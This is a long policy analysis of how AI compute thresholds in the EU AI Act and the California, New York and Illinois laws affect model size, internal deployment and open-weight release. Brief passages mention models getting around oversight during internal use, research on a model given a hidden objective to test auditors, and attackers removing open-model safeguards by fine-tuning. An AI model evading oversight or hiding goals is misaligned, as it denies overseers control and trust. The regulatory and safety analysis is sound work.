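The EU's upper-tier duties all start at 10^25 FLOP, so a model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP is subject to all of them, while a nearly identical one trained with 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP is presumptively exempt.

A hypothetical example shows how far up the scale this matters. Suppose a training run at exactly 10^25 FLOP costs €40 million, and the cost rises in proportion to compute. Suppose also that four times the compute doubles the margin a model earns. Some developers have better customers than others, so each has its own preferred size, at which its profit is highest. If that size is x times the threshold, cutting the run back to the threshold lowers the developer's profit by

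€40 million × (√x − 1)²

If the duties cost €1 million, a developer that prefers 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should cut its compute to the threshold. Profit changes little near its peak, so the developer would lose only about €0.4 million. A developer that prefers 2 × 10^25 FLOP would lose €6.9 million by cutting and should comply instead. The break-even point is about 1.34 × 10^25 FLOP. It rises to 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP if the duties cost €10 million, which is roughly what the harshest critics' view implies.

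The developer has to make this choice before training, because afterwards a smaller model would mean paying for a second run.

### How economists detect bunching

Economists count cases in narrow size bands and fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold. They use the curve to estimate how many cases would have fallen in the bands near the threshold without the rule. The table applies this method to an imaginary market with far more large models than the real one.

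| Training compute (10^25 FLOP) | Models expected from the curve | Models observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 26 | 27 | +1 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 23 | 22 | −1 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 20 | 33 | +13 |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 18 | 8 | −10 |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 16 | 13 | −3 |
| 1.2 to 1.3 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

There are 13 more models than expected just below the threshold and 13 fewer just above it, which suggests that developers shrank 13 models to stay under it. Those 13 are 38% of the 34 models expected between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the shortfall above the threshold were larger than the excess below it, developers might have abandoned some models, and only those would reduce the number of public models.

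A count of 20 typically varies by four or five, so an excess of 13 is hard to explain by chance. In a market a tenth of the size, the same behaviour would add about one model to a band that normally holds two, which would be indistinguishable from chance.

### French firms with 49 employees

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied a well-known case of bunching. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and report monthly on its labour contracts. Dismissing ten or more workers at once also becomes more expensive.

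The researchers used tax records covering every French firm from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million firms a year. Their main results come from data on about 200,000 manufacturing firms in 2000.

In most countries, the number of firms falls steadily with size, following a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In France, the line breaks at 50 employees. There are too many firms with about 46 to 49 employees, with a spike at 49, and too few with 50 to about 59. Above that, the line resumes its old slope at a lower level. A one-off cost would explain the excess and the shortage around the threshold, but the lower line for bigger firms suggests a cost that grows with every worker.

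Garicano and colleagues fitted a model of firm size to these features and found that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimate depends on how quickly a firm's returns diminish as it grows, and other plausible assumptions gave figures from 0.7% to 5.9%. To their surprise, the fixed part of the cost was negative, which offset most of the jump in costs at the threshold. Hiring the fiftieth worker therefore raised a firm's costs by about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, or roughly €6,700.

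Even so, many firms stayed just below the threshold. Of firms with 49 employees, 12% stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of firms with 52. Firms just below the threshold were also unusually productive for their size, as we would expect if the threshold kept some of them from growing.

The study estimates the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if French wages could adjust freely. These figures depend on how labour markets work and have no obvious counterpart for AI models.

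Bunching is sometimes harder to see. Studies of size-based rules in countries such as Italy and India found that firms grew more slowly just below a threshold, but found little effect on the overall distribution of firm sizes. Garicano and colleagues suggest that overlapping rules, uneven enforcement or inaccurate employment data may have hidden the bunching. All three problems apply to AI. The EU alone has thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, enforcement is only months old, and outsiders mostly have to guess how much compute a developer used.

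### What carries over to AI

The French evidence shows that a modest jump in cost can change how large a company chooses to be. Some developers would probably respond the same way if their planned model were barely above the threshold.

But a French manufacturer can stay at 49 employees for years and remain competitive, while an AI model soon goes out of date. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a developer's preferred training compute grew that fast, it would rise from the threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 1.34 × 10^25 in just over two months and to 5 × 10^25 in a year. In the example, staying below the threshold would then cost the developer about €61 million and save it €1 million. The real loss could be larger, because a company with a weaker model also loses customers to its rivals.

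Bunching is therefore more likely among developers whose budgets grow slowly, but many of these are far below the threshold. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two models for "sovereign AI", gives the larger model's training compute as 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and points out that neither model falls under the EU's stricter rules. The developer clearly knew about the threshold, but the larger model used less than a twentieth of that compute, so avoiding the rules is a poor explanation for its size.

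Another difference is that French firms pay more for every worker they add, whereas most of the AI duties cost about the same for a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP as for one at 4 × 10^25. A mostly fixed cost should lead to more models just below the threshold and fewer just above it, without reducing the number of much larger models. Researchers would have to find the effect in a narrow range, where small errors in the data matter most.

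Staying below 10^25 FLOP also doesn't guarantee that a developer avoids the EU's duties for systemic-risk models, because the Commission can designate models trained with less compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. A developer that limits a very capable model's training compute to stay below the threshold might give up some performance and still face the duties.

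### The models around 10^25 FLOP

The best public data come from Epoch AI, which searched company announcements, benchmark rankings and popular downloads for models above 10^25 FLOP. Its list ends around mid-2025 and contains 33 models. The table groups them by Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute, in bands of unequal width.

| Estimated training compute | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 |
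| 1.3 to 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 |
| 2.1 to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 |
| 4.1 to 10 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 2 |
| Probably above 10^25 FLOP, no figure given | 8 |

The first band contains six models: Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Mistral Large, GLM-4, Pangu Ultra and Aramco's Metabrain. It should be nearly empty if developers were avoiding the threshold.

This is weak evidence against bunching, because the list ends at about the time the duties began to apply, in August 2025. Some of the models are older than the law, including both Inflection models, which Heim and Koessler counted as above the threshold in July 2024, a month before the AI Act entered into force. The list is more useful as a baseline, since a shortage in the same band among models trained from 2026 onwards would be a reason to suspect bunching.

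Many of the estimates are also too rough to show which side of the threshold a model is on. Inflection's developers said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25, just above the threshold, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much compute.

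When developers publish too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put at least two models above the threshold that were actually below it. Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and one of Meta's Llama 3 models was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 but estimated at 2.0 × 10^25.

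Errors of this size could hide strong bunching. Garicano and colleagues show that a typical error of about 65% in employee counts would make the French effect almost invisible on a graph, even with data on thousands of firms. The break was also fainter when they measured the same firms' employment in a different way.

Counts of models are less complete below the threshold than above it. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP, but it can't confidently rule out that they are above it. It also warns that its database of notable models could miss most published models trained with far less compute than the leading ones, such as 10^23 FLOP today. A bunching test needs equally complete counts on both sides of the threshold. Otherwise, it could miss a bulge below the threshold because nobody recorded those models.

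Disclosure has also worsened. Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) noted that DeepSeek was the only developer of the new reasoning models to have shared details of its training methods or compute. The study was prepared for the European Commission's research centre, so lack of interest is unlikely to explain why it had so little information to work with.

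The AI Office could run a much better test, because it can demand information from developers on both sides of the threshold. It would still have only a few dozen large models to compare. Pooling several years of data would add more models, but growth in compute over those years would also change the distribution of training compute for reasons unrelated to the law.

### Other reasons to train a smaller model

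Even before compute thresholds existed, companies had good reason to make models smaller, because a model with fewer parameters needs less computation for each answer. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), the AI policy writer Dean Ball reported a rumour that the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then on offer were 80% to 90% smaller than the originals. He also cited an open model from the AI company Cohere that outperformed the first GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

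A model with fewer parameters doesn't always take less compute to train, since a developer can train it on more data. A change in parameter counts would therefore be weak evidence about whether developers were responding to the law.

Chip supply also limits model size, especially in China, where a developer may train a smaller model than it would like because it can't get enough chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. The chip shortage hasn't kept all Chinese models below 10^25 FLOP, since Epoch AI's list of 33 models above that level includes Doubao-pro, GLM-4-Plus and Pangu Ultra. It probably matters more at 10^26 FLOP.

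Running costs and chip shortages should affect model sizes gradually, so there is no reason to expect them to cause a sudden break at exactly 10^25 FLOP. If one appeared there after the Act took effect, and at no other round number, the Act's duties would be the most likely explanation.

### The dispute over compute as a trigger

Ball argued in 2024 that developers already try to get the same results with less compute because compute costs money, and that a legal threshold gives them one more reason to do so. He contrasted this with laws such as the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks differently according to their size. Those laws also create bad incentives, he wrote, but companies generally want to grow.

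Ball was right about efficiency, but developers won't necessarily use less compute in total. Erben and colleagues observe that the industry has tended to use its efficiency gains to build larger models instead of spending less. The fivefold annual growth in training compute is consistent with this. Ball's argument applies best to a company with a fixed goal, such as a model that is just good enough for customer service. Such a company might reach its goal below the threshold and stop there, with or without the law.

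Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds hard to evade because, with the same methods, a model trained with less compute is generally less capable and therefore less risky. On this view, keeping a model just below the threshold is partly harmless, since using less compute also reduces the risk that the law is meant to address. But a cut from 1.1 to 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP would barely change the risk, and it would still remove the duty to test the model.

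Capability can also grow without any increase in the training compute that a law counts. Erben and colleagues say the link between the two has weakened, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that developers could end up managing their compute figures instead of their risks. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose better accounting as a remedy in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. Developers would file itemised reports that regulators could audit, and compute used only to reduce risks to society would not count. Clear rules make bunching easier to detect, but an honest developer can also use them to work out exactly how much compute it has to cut.

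Using compute only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, also weakens the incentive to keep models just below the threshold. Few developers will shrink a model to avoid €1 million in tests, but far more would do so if crossing the threshold automatically required €10 million of safeguards.

Judging every model by its dangerous abilities instead of its compute has its own incentive problem. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in 2024 that someone would have to test every new model, which would be "a death knell for many startups". If a law instead applied only once a developer had found a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for one, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A developer that stops looking may release something harmful without knowing it, which is more serious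 than the small loss of performance from trimming compute to stay below a threshold.

### Higher and moving thresholds

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. This would also give developers less reason to keep models just below the threshold. A training run at the new threshold costs about ten times as much as one at the current threshold, so a €1 million duty would be a much smaller share of the project's cost. In the example, only developers that preferred a size within about 10% of the new threshold would gain by staying below it.

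Erben and colleagues also suggest that the threshold could follow the industry, for instance by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. That run is currently Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. A moving threshold keeps the rules focused on the leading models, but it could make bunching last longer. A growing developer soon has to cross a fixed threshold. If the threshold rises as fast as the compute it plans to use, a developer slightly behind the leaders could stay just below it year after year, like the French firms with 49 employees. But it would have to guess where the threshold will be when its next model is ready, so it might leave a wide safety margin or give up trying to stay below.

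### Regulating large companies instead

Ball and Yale law professor Ramakrishnan would rather base the rules on the company than on the model. Their example law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They argue that companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would rarely need to update the figure. Such a law could also cover risks that don't come from any single model, like poor protection of secret training methods.

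A company above the spending limit would gain nothing by trimming a training run, because the duties would apply whatever the size of its next model. The largest developers could hardly get below the limit anyway. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Much of that compute will serve customers, but even if only a tenth of the money went on research and development, it would be five times the limit. Epoch AI had earlier found that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments, not final training runs, so a spending rule would cover a lot of work that a threshold for single models leaves out.

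A spending limit would still encourage bunching, but of companies instead of models. A developer spending $950 million a year might postpone a project to stay below $1 billion. Ball is right that companies generally want to grow, but the French rules, which also depend on company size, did hold some firms back. In an average year about 550 firms grew past 49 employees, while about 700 grew past 47. Few AI developers would be close to $1 billion at any one time, so the number of models affected should be small. But those developers would gain more by staying below the limit, since crossing it would bring all their work under the law at once.

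Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that companies might try to restructure to escape the rule, but they argue that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that an attempt would be easy to notice in such a small industry. They are less confident about dangerous models from companies below the limit, and admit they have no very good answer if such models become common.

They also discuss a mixed design, in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP brings the whole company under the law. California's and New York's rules for large developers come close to this. This design gives a company a reason to keep all its models below the threshold. Once one model crosses it, keeping a later model below spares the company only the report on that model, and it still needs a company-wide safety framework.

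The number of models companies release depends more on what the law requires at each launch than on whether its threshold is based on compute or spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies could report at regular intervals on all their models together, with an extra report before any decision that substantially raises capability or risk. A company could then release a minor model between regular reports at almost no extra legal cost. A rule requiring a full set of tests for every launch by a large company would burden small models that a compute threshold would exempt.

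## Do the rules make internal use more attractive than release?

The rules make internal use slightly more attractive, because some duties start only when a company releases a model. But this advantage is small, and companies have much stronger reasons to keep a model internal. California's law already imposes duties on internal use, New York's will do so from January 2027, and Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It is unsettled whether the EU AI Act does the same.

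### What a company saves by not releasing

Only the duties that begin with release affect the choice, because the company has to meet the others either way.

Suppose those duties cost €1 million, cause no delay and carry no risk of a fine, and that keeping the model internal is worth €300 million to the company. The duties then change the company's decision only if release would earn between €300 million and €301 million. Below that range, the company would keep the model internal even without the law, and above it, the company would release the model despite the law. If testing also delayed the launch by 20 business days, at a cost of €31 million as in the earlier example, the range would widen from €1 million to €32 million.

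A company can also keep a large model internal and release a smaller one distilled from it. The European Commission counts the large model's compute toward the smaller model's total only when it is used to generate private training text. Suppose an internal model with 400 billion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens. At about two FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on that text takes another 1.5 × 10^24. The total of 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP is well below the EU threshold, even if the internal model was far above it. If the company had to discard two-thirds of the generated text and still needed 5 trillion tokens for training, generation alone would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the small model over the threshold.

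This route is legally risky because the AI Office could argue that the small model is a version of the large one, so that releasing it places the large one on the market. The Commission's guidelines mention that distillation makes it hard to tell whether two models are distinct, but they don't settle whether a distilled model counts as a version of the original.

As first signed, New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The amended definition, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such clause.

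### Does the EU AI Act cover models that stay inside the company?

Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume a model is outside the Act just because they never release it. Her example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, where an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI itself.

At first sight, the Act seems to exempt models that a company uses only internally. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model but leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that a provider's duties should apply once the model is on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it as part of a commercial activity, and a company hasn't obviously done that if its own researchers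 are the only users.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the detailed case that the Act covers internal use. Its most persuasive argument depends on the difference between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with an interface, tools and permissions. Under Article 3(11), a company "puts into service" a system when it supplies the system for first use, including for its own use in the Union. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model's parameters can't do much on their own, so nearly every useful internal model is part of a system. On this reading, a developer places a model on the market when its engineers in Dublin start using a coding agent built on it.

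Pistillo also suggests that "commercial activity" could include any use within the provider's own business, though he concedes that this would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. He adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

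The opposing reading starts from Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. The article mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems, but only placing on the market for general-purpose models. The difference looks deliberate, and a recital can't override an article. Pistillo himself relies on that principle to reject a broad research exemption that Recital 109 seems to offer.

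Recital 97 also contains an exemption, which he mentions only in a footnote. The duties should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. The exemption is probably the best argument against him, because "in any case" suggests that it overrides the rule about systems.

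The Commission's guidelines include the converse of that exemption among their examples of placing on the market: internal use that is essential to a product or service for outsiders, or that affects the rights of people in the Union. Pistillo cites this example to support his argument but leaves out the two conditions, which make it much narrower.

Much therefore depends on what counts as "essential". A model that screens users' requests to a public chatbot is essential to that service, and one that sorts job applications affects people's rights. A model that proposes experiments for a product two years away is harder to fit into either category. A large model used to train a smaller one by distillation is a borderline case, because the smaller model couldn't exist without it but doesn't need it to run.

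### Research exemptions and geography

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Research aimed at a product doesn't qualify, but the Act doesn't define either type of research. Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which is more lenient towards small experiments under controlled conditions than towards product development. Under that test, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train with a flaw in order to study the flaw. It probably wouldn't cover AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google built on its Gemini models and used to improve its data centres and AI training.

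Companies could reasonably reply that the GDPR counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific, and that some clearly scientific projects, such as CERN's Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. Pistillo accepts that the boundary is unclear. Article 2(8) separately exempts research and testing before anyone puts the model into service, so a company's experiments on an unfinished model remain outside the Act.

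The location of internal use could matter as much as its purpose. A system is put into service only if it is used in the Union, so an American developer might avoid the duties by keeping an internal model away from its European staff. Pistillo argues that sending the model's output to colleagues in Europe could be enough to bring the model under the Act. But the clause he relies on refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models.

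A company that plans to release a model in Europe later gains very little by using it internally first, because it has to do the risk work from the start of training anyway. Only a model that never reaches the EU market could avoid most of the duties.

Only the Court of Justice can settle these questions. For now, the Act probably covers internal models that a public service depends on, but probably not a pure research model used only outside Europe. It's unclear whether it covers a coding assistant that a company's staff use worldwide. The duty to report incidents is also uncertain. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

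### Internal use under three American laws

The American laws are clearer because they mention internal use. Illinois became the third state with such a law, after California and New York, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois law uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The table shows the duties of large developers.

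| Duty | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register with the state | No | Every two years | Every year, from 2027 |
| Publish a framework that covers internal use | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on a schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | As in New York |
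| Pay for an independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Publish a report on the model | By release | By release | By release |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a company's framework to explain how the company reviews a model's risks before deciding to release the model or "use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the security of unreleased parameters and the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight during internal use. The New York State Senate's text repeats these requirements almost word for word and requires the description to be "in detail". Both laws also require companies to report critical safety incidents involving models they haven't released.

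Illinois goes further. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the final vote, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee, so the duty applies even to training. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the signed law requires the statement from January 2027 and an audit from January 2028. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms that the signed law kept the provision on summaries of internal-use risks.

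The auditor checks the whole framework, including the parts on internal use. A large developer can't avoid the audit by keeping its newest model internal, so the audit's cost shouldn't discourage release.

In all three states, the public report on a new model is the main duty that a company can avoid by not releasing the model. The report can be part of a system card, so avoiding it saves little. A company can also share a model with outsiders without publishing the report if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Illinois also exempts sharing for research on the model. Giving a model to partners so that they can secure their own software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would probably still count as deployment.

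These laws leave two gaps. An internal model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is below the American thresholds and may also be outside the EU Act. A model that a company trains and uses entirely in states other than New York and Illinois may also avoid both of those states' laws. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, and Illinois has a similar test.

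### Are companies keeping models internal for longer?

There is too little public data to tell, because companies rarely say when their staff first used a model. One exception is GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before release, according to the system card that Pistillo cites. That release was in March 2023, before the EU had adopted its threshold, so the threshold duties can't explain the wait. Nobody appears to have collected enough of these dates to show whether the gap between internal use and release has grown since August 2025.

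Pistillo reports that AI researchers commonly believe the models companies use internally are often their most capable. That alone doesn't show that companies are waiting longer to release models, since every model exists for a while before its release.

The public sometimes learns of unreleased models through accidents, as it did with the model in the Hugging Face break-in, or through research papers. OpenAI trained a model similar to GPT-2, its 2019 language model, but forced most of the parameters to zero so that researchers could trace its computations. Another research team gave a model a hidden objective to test whether auditors could find it. Few customers would want either model, and the first was almost certainly far below any threshold. Counting every unreleased model would therefore greatly exaggerate how many the rules could have kept from the public.

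Different reasons for withholding should lead companies to hold back different models:

- A company short of chips would hold back the models that are most expensive to run, and release them when it had more capacity.
- Security worries would affect models that are good at hacking, whatever their training compute.
- A company protecting its lead would keep the models that most speed up its own research, at least until a rival caught up.
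- Threshold duties would mainly affect models with little expected revenue, and companies would still release similar models trained with slightly less compute.

The known cases don't fit the last pattern. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and OpenAI delayed Astra because of their hacking abilities, and both were leading models with a large potential market. The people Field and colleagues interviewed also gave competitors, scarce compute and security as the main reasons. Release also carries a political risk unrelated to training compute. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) points out that the government can suspend a flagship product with little warning.

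### What happens when duties cover internal use?

Extending duties to internal use should make companies less inclined to withhold models. If €600,000 of the €1 million in the earlier example also applied to internal use, a company would save only €400,000 by not releasing. The law would then change the decision only if release would otherwise be more profitable than internal use by less than €400,000.

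Keeping a model internal always spares a company some work. If it releases the model, it has to publish a report, may have to give outside evaluators access after launch, and must deal with incidents caused by its customers. In the EU, it also risks an order to withdraw the model.

Wider duties also make a large model more expensive whether or not the company releases it, so a developer that hasn't started training has slightly more reason to build a smaller model, or none. At current cost estimates, this should matter only for projects that would barely break even.

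California's summaries of internal-use risks could help show whether companies respond in this way, but the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. Illinois will require companies to publish their auditors' reports, with redactions, from 2028. Those reports may give outsiders their first regular view of how companies manage models they haven't released.

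## Do thresholds discourage companies from publishing model weights?

Compute thresholds may discourage a few companies from publishing model weights, but there is little sign of it so far. The EU AI Act imposes the same duties on open-weight and hosted models above 10^25 FLOP, so keeping the weights private doesn't exempt a company from any of them. The main deterrent is the duty to assess a model's risks before release, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Developers have continued to publish large open models since the duties took effect in August 2025, and Meta, which now keeps its best model closed, gives other reasons for doing so.

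A new cost would still discourage open-weight releases more than any other kind. Open weights bring in little direct revenue, so the developer must weigh the cost against vaguer benefits such as recruitment and reputation, as with the research model in the earlier example. The developer also loses control of the model once it publishes the weights.

### What the open-source exemption is worth

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of an open-source model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is exempt from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, writing documentation for companies that build on the model and, if based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. This exemption ends if the model becomes a systemic-risk model.

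Crossing the threshold is therefore more expensive for an open developer. By The Future Society's figures, a closed developer takes on about €620,000 of evaluation work at 10^25 FLOP and has already paid for much of its documentation. An open developer may also have to pay up to €360,000 for documentation, for a total of about €980,000. In the earlier example of a developer choosing a model's size, this extra cost raises the largest training run worth trimming to stay below the threshold from about 1.26 to 1.34 × 10^25 FLOP. The actual cost difference is probably smaller, because an open developer must already publish the model's architecture and instructions for use to qualify for the exemption.

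Many open-weight developers can't lose the exemption because they don't qualify for it. The European Commission requires a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence limited to non-commercial use doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do above 700 million monthly users. The developer also can't charge for the model or offer it only on its own website alongside paid advertisements, although it can sell optional support.

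### Safeguards that anyone can remove

The developer of a hosted model can filter requests, ban accounts and switch the model off, but it gives up these controls when it publishes the weights. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out that attackers can remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it and then distribute the result. The original developer can't see what they do with the model or take the weights back.

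Under the EU's risk assessment, a hosted model may pass because its safeguards keep the risk acceptable, while the same model fails as a download because users can remove those safeguards. The company could then offer it only as a hosted service, which would reduce the number of open models but not the number available to the public. Developers can test in advance how risky a model would be as a download. Before releasing gpt-oss, its 2025 family of open-weight models, OpenAI fine-tuned the models as an attacker might and evaluated the results, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic analysis of open-weight release.

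The expected penalty is also harder to limit. If the Commission requests a recall, the developer can delete its own download page, but copies will remain on other people's computers. The developer may also learn of serious incidents only from the news.

### Who answers for a modified model?

Companies that adapt an open model rarely take on the duties of a model provider, because those duties apply only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If a company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

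Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than this limit. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The limit, a third of the compute Meta used to train the model, is more than 50,000 times that amount.

If the original model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, a company that modifies it enough to pass the limit only has to document its own changes and new training data. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified version automatically counts as one too, and the company must notify the Commission and carry out the risk work itself. Companies planning a lot of extra training therefore have a reason to start from a smaller open model, which makes very large open models slightly less useful to them.

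The high limit helps open-weight developers, since small companies can build on their models without a compliance department. But it also means that someone who removes a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning doesn't become responsible for the model. The Commission reasons that a developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the limit will change the risks, which implies that it expects the developer to foresee the effects of smaller ones.

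### American rules that favoured open weights

A compute threshold can also give companies a reason to publish. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an export control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The control did not cover weights that a company had already published. *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, also describes the control as limited to closed models.

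A company that wanted to run its closed model on servers abroad would have needed a licence or an exception for a trusted destination. It could have avoided needing either by publishing the weights, but competitors would then have had the model for free. No company would give away a flagship model that earned hundreds of millions of euros just to avoid applying for a licence. The rule would have mattered most to a company already close to publishing, such as one that expected to benefit mainly from wide adoption.

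Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced shortly before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline that it would rescind the rule. The department also told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports.

The White House's voluntary review of 2026 seems to create a similar incentive without a compute threshold. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August that the unpublished framework covered only closed "state-of-the-art" models. It suggested that open models were excluded because a safety review achieves little if users can remove the safeguards, and because the administration wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones. But the advantage for open models is small. The government's intervention delayed GPT-5.6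 by 13 days, and few companies would give up subscription revenue to avoid that delay.

### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Most open-weight developers publish on Hugging Face, where each model, dataset or demonstration app can have a "card" that describes it. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected about 4.2 million cards from repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after enforcement of the AI Act began. They searched for the Act's name, its number and the abbreviation "AIA", and found 2,000 matches. Two of the researchers read every match and independently sorted it into one of six categories. They agreed on 95% of the cards and settled the rest by discussion.

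They discarded 606 matches because the card wasn't in English, mentioned the Act only in passing or didn't refer to it at all. That left 1,394 cards, or about one in 3,000. Of these, 1,012 described models, and 94% of the model cards contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some developers wrote that their model complied, while others passed the responsibility to users. Few explained how they had complied.

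Only nine cards argued that the Act, or part of it, didn't apply. One developer treated 10^23 FLOP as a legal threshold in the Act, although that figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Mistakes like this could deter some developers unnecessarily. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says that leading Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters must meet the full systemic-risk duties. The Act contains no such test. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the Act's systemic-risk threshold.

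The researchers also searched about a million discussions and found one case of a company withdrawing models. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators from 2022, announced that it had retired them partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act" and partly to tidy up its range of models. The threshold can't explain the decision, because image generators of that period were trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. But the case suggests that companies may avoid legal work by dropping old open models that earn nothing.

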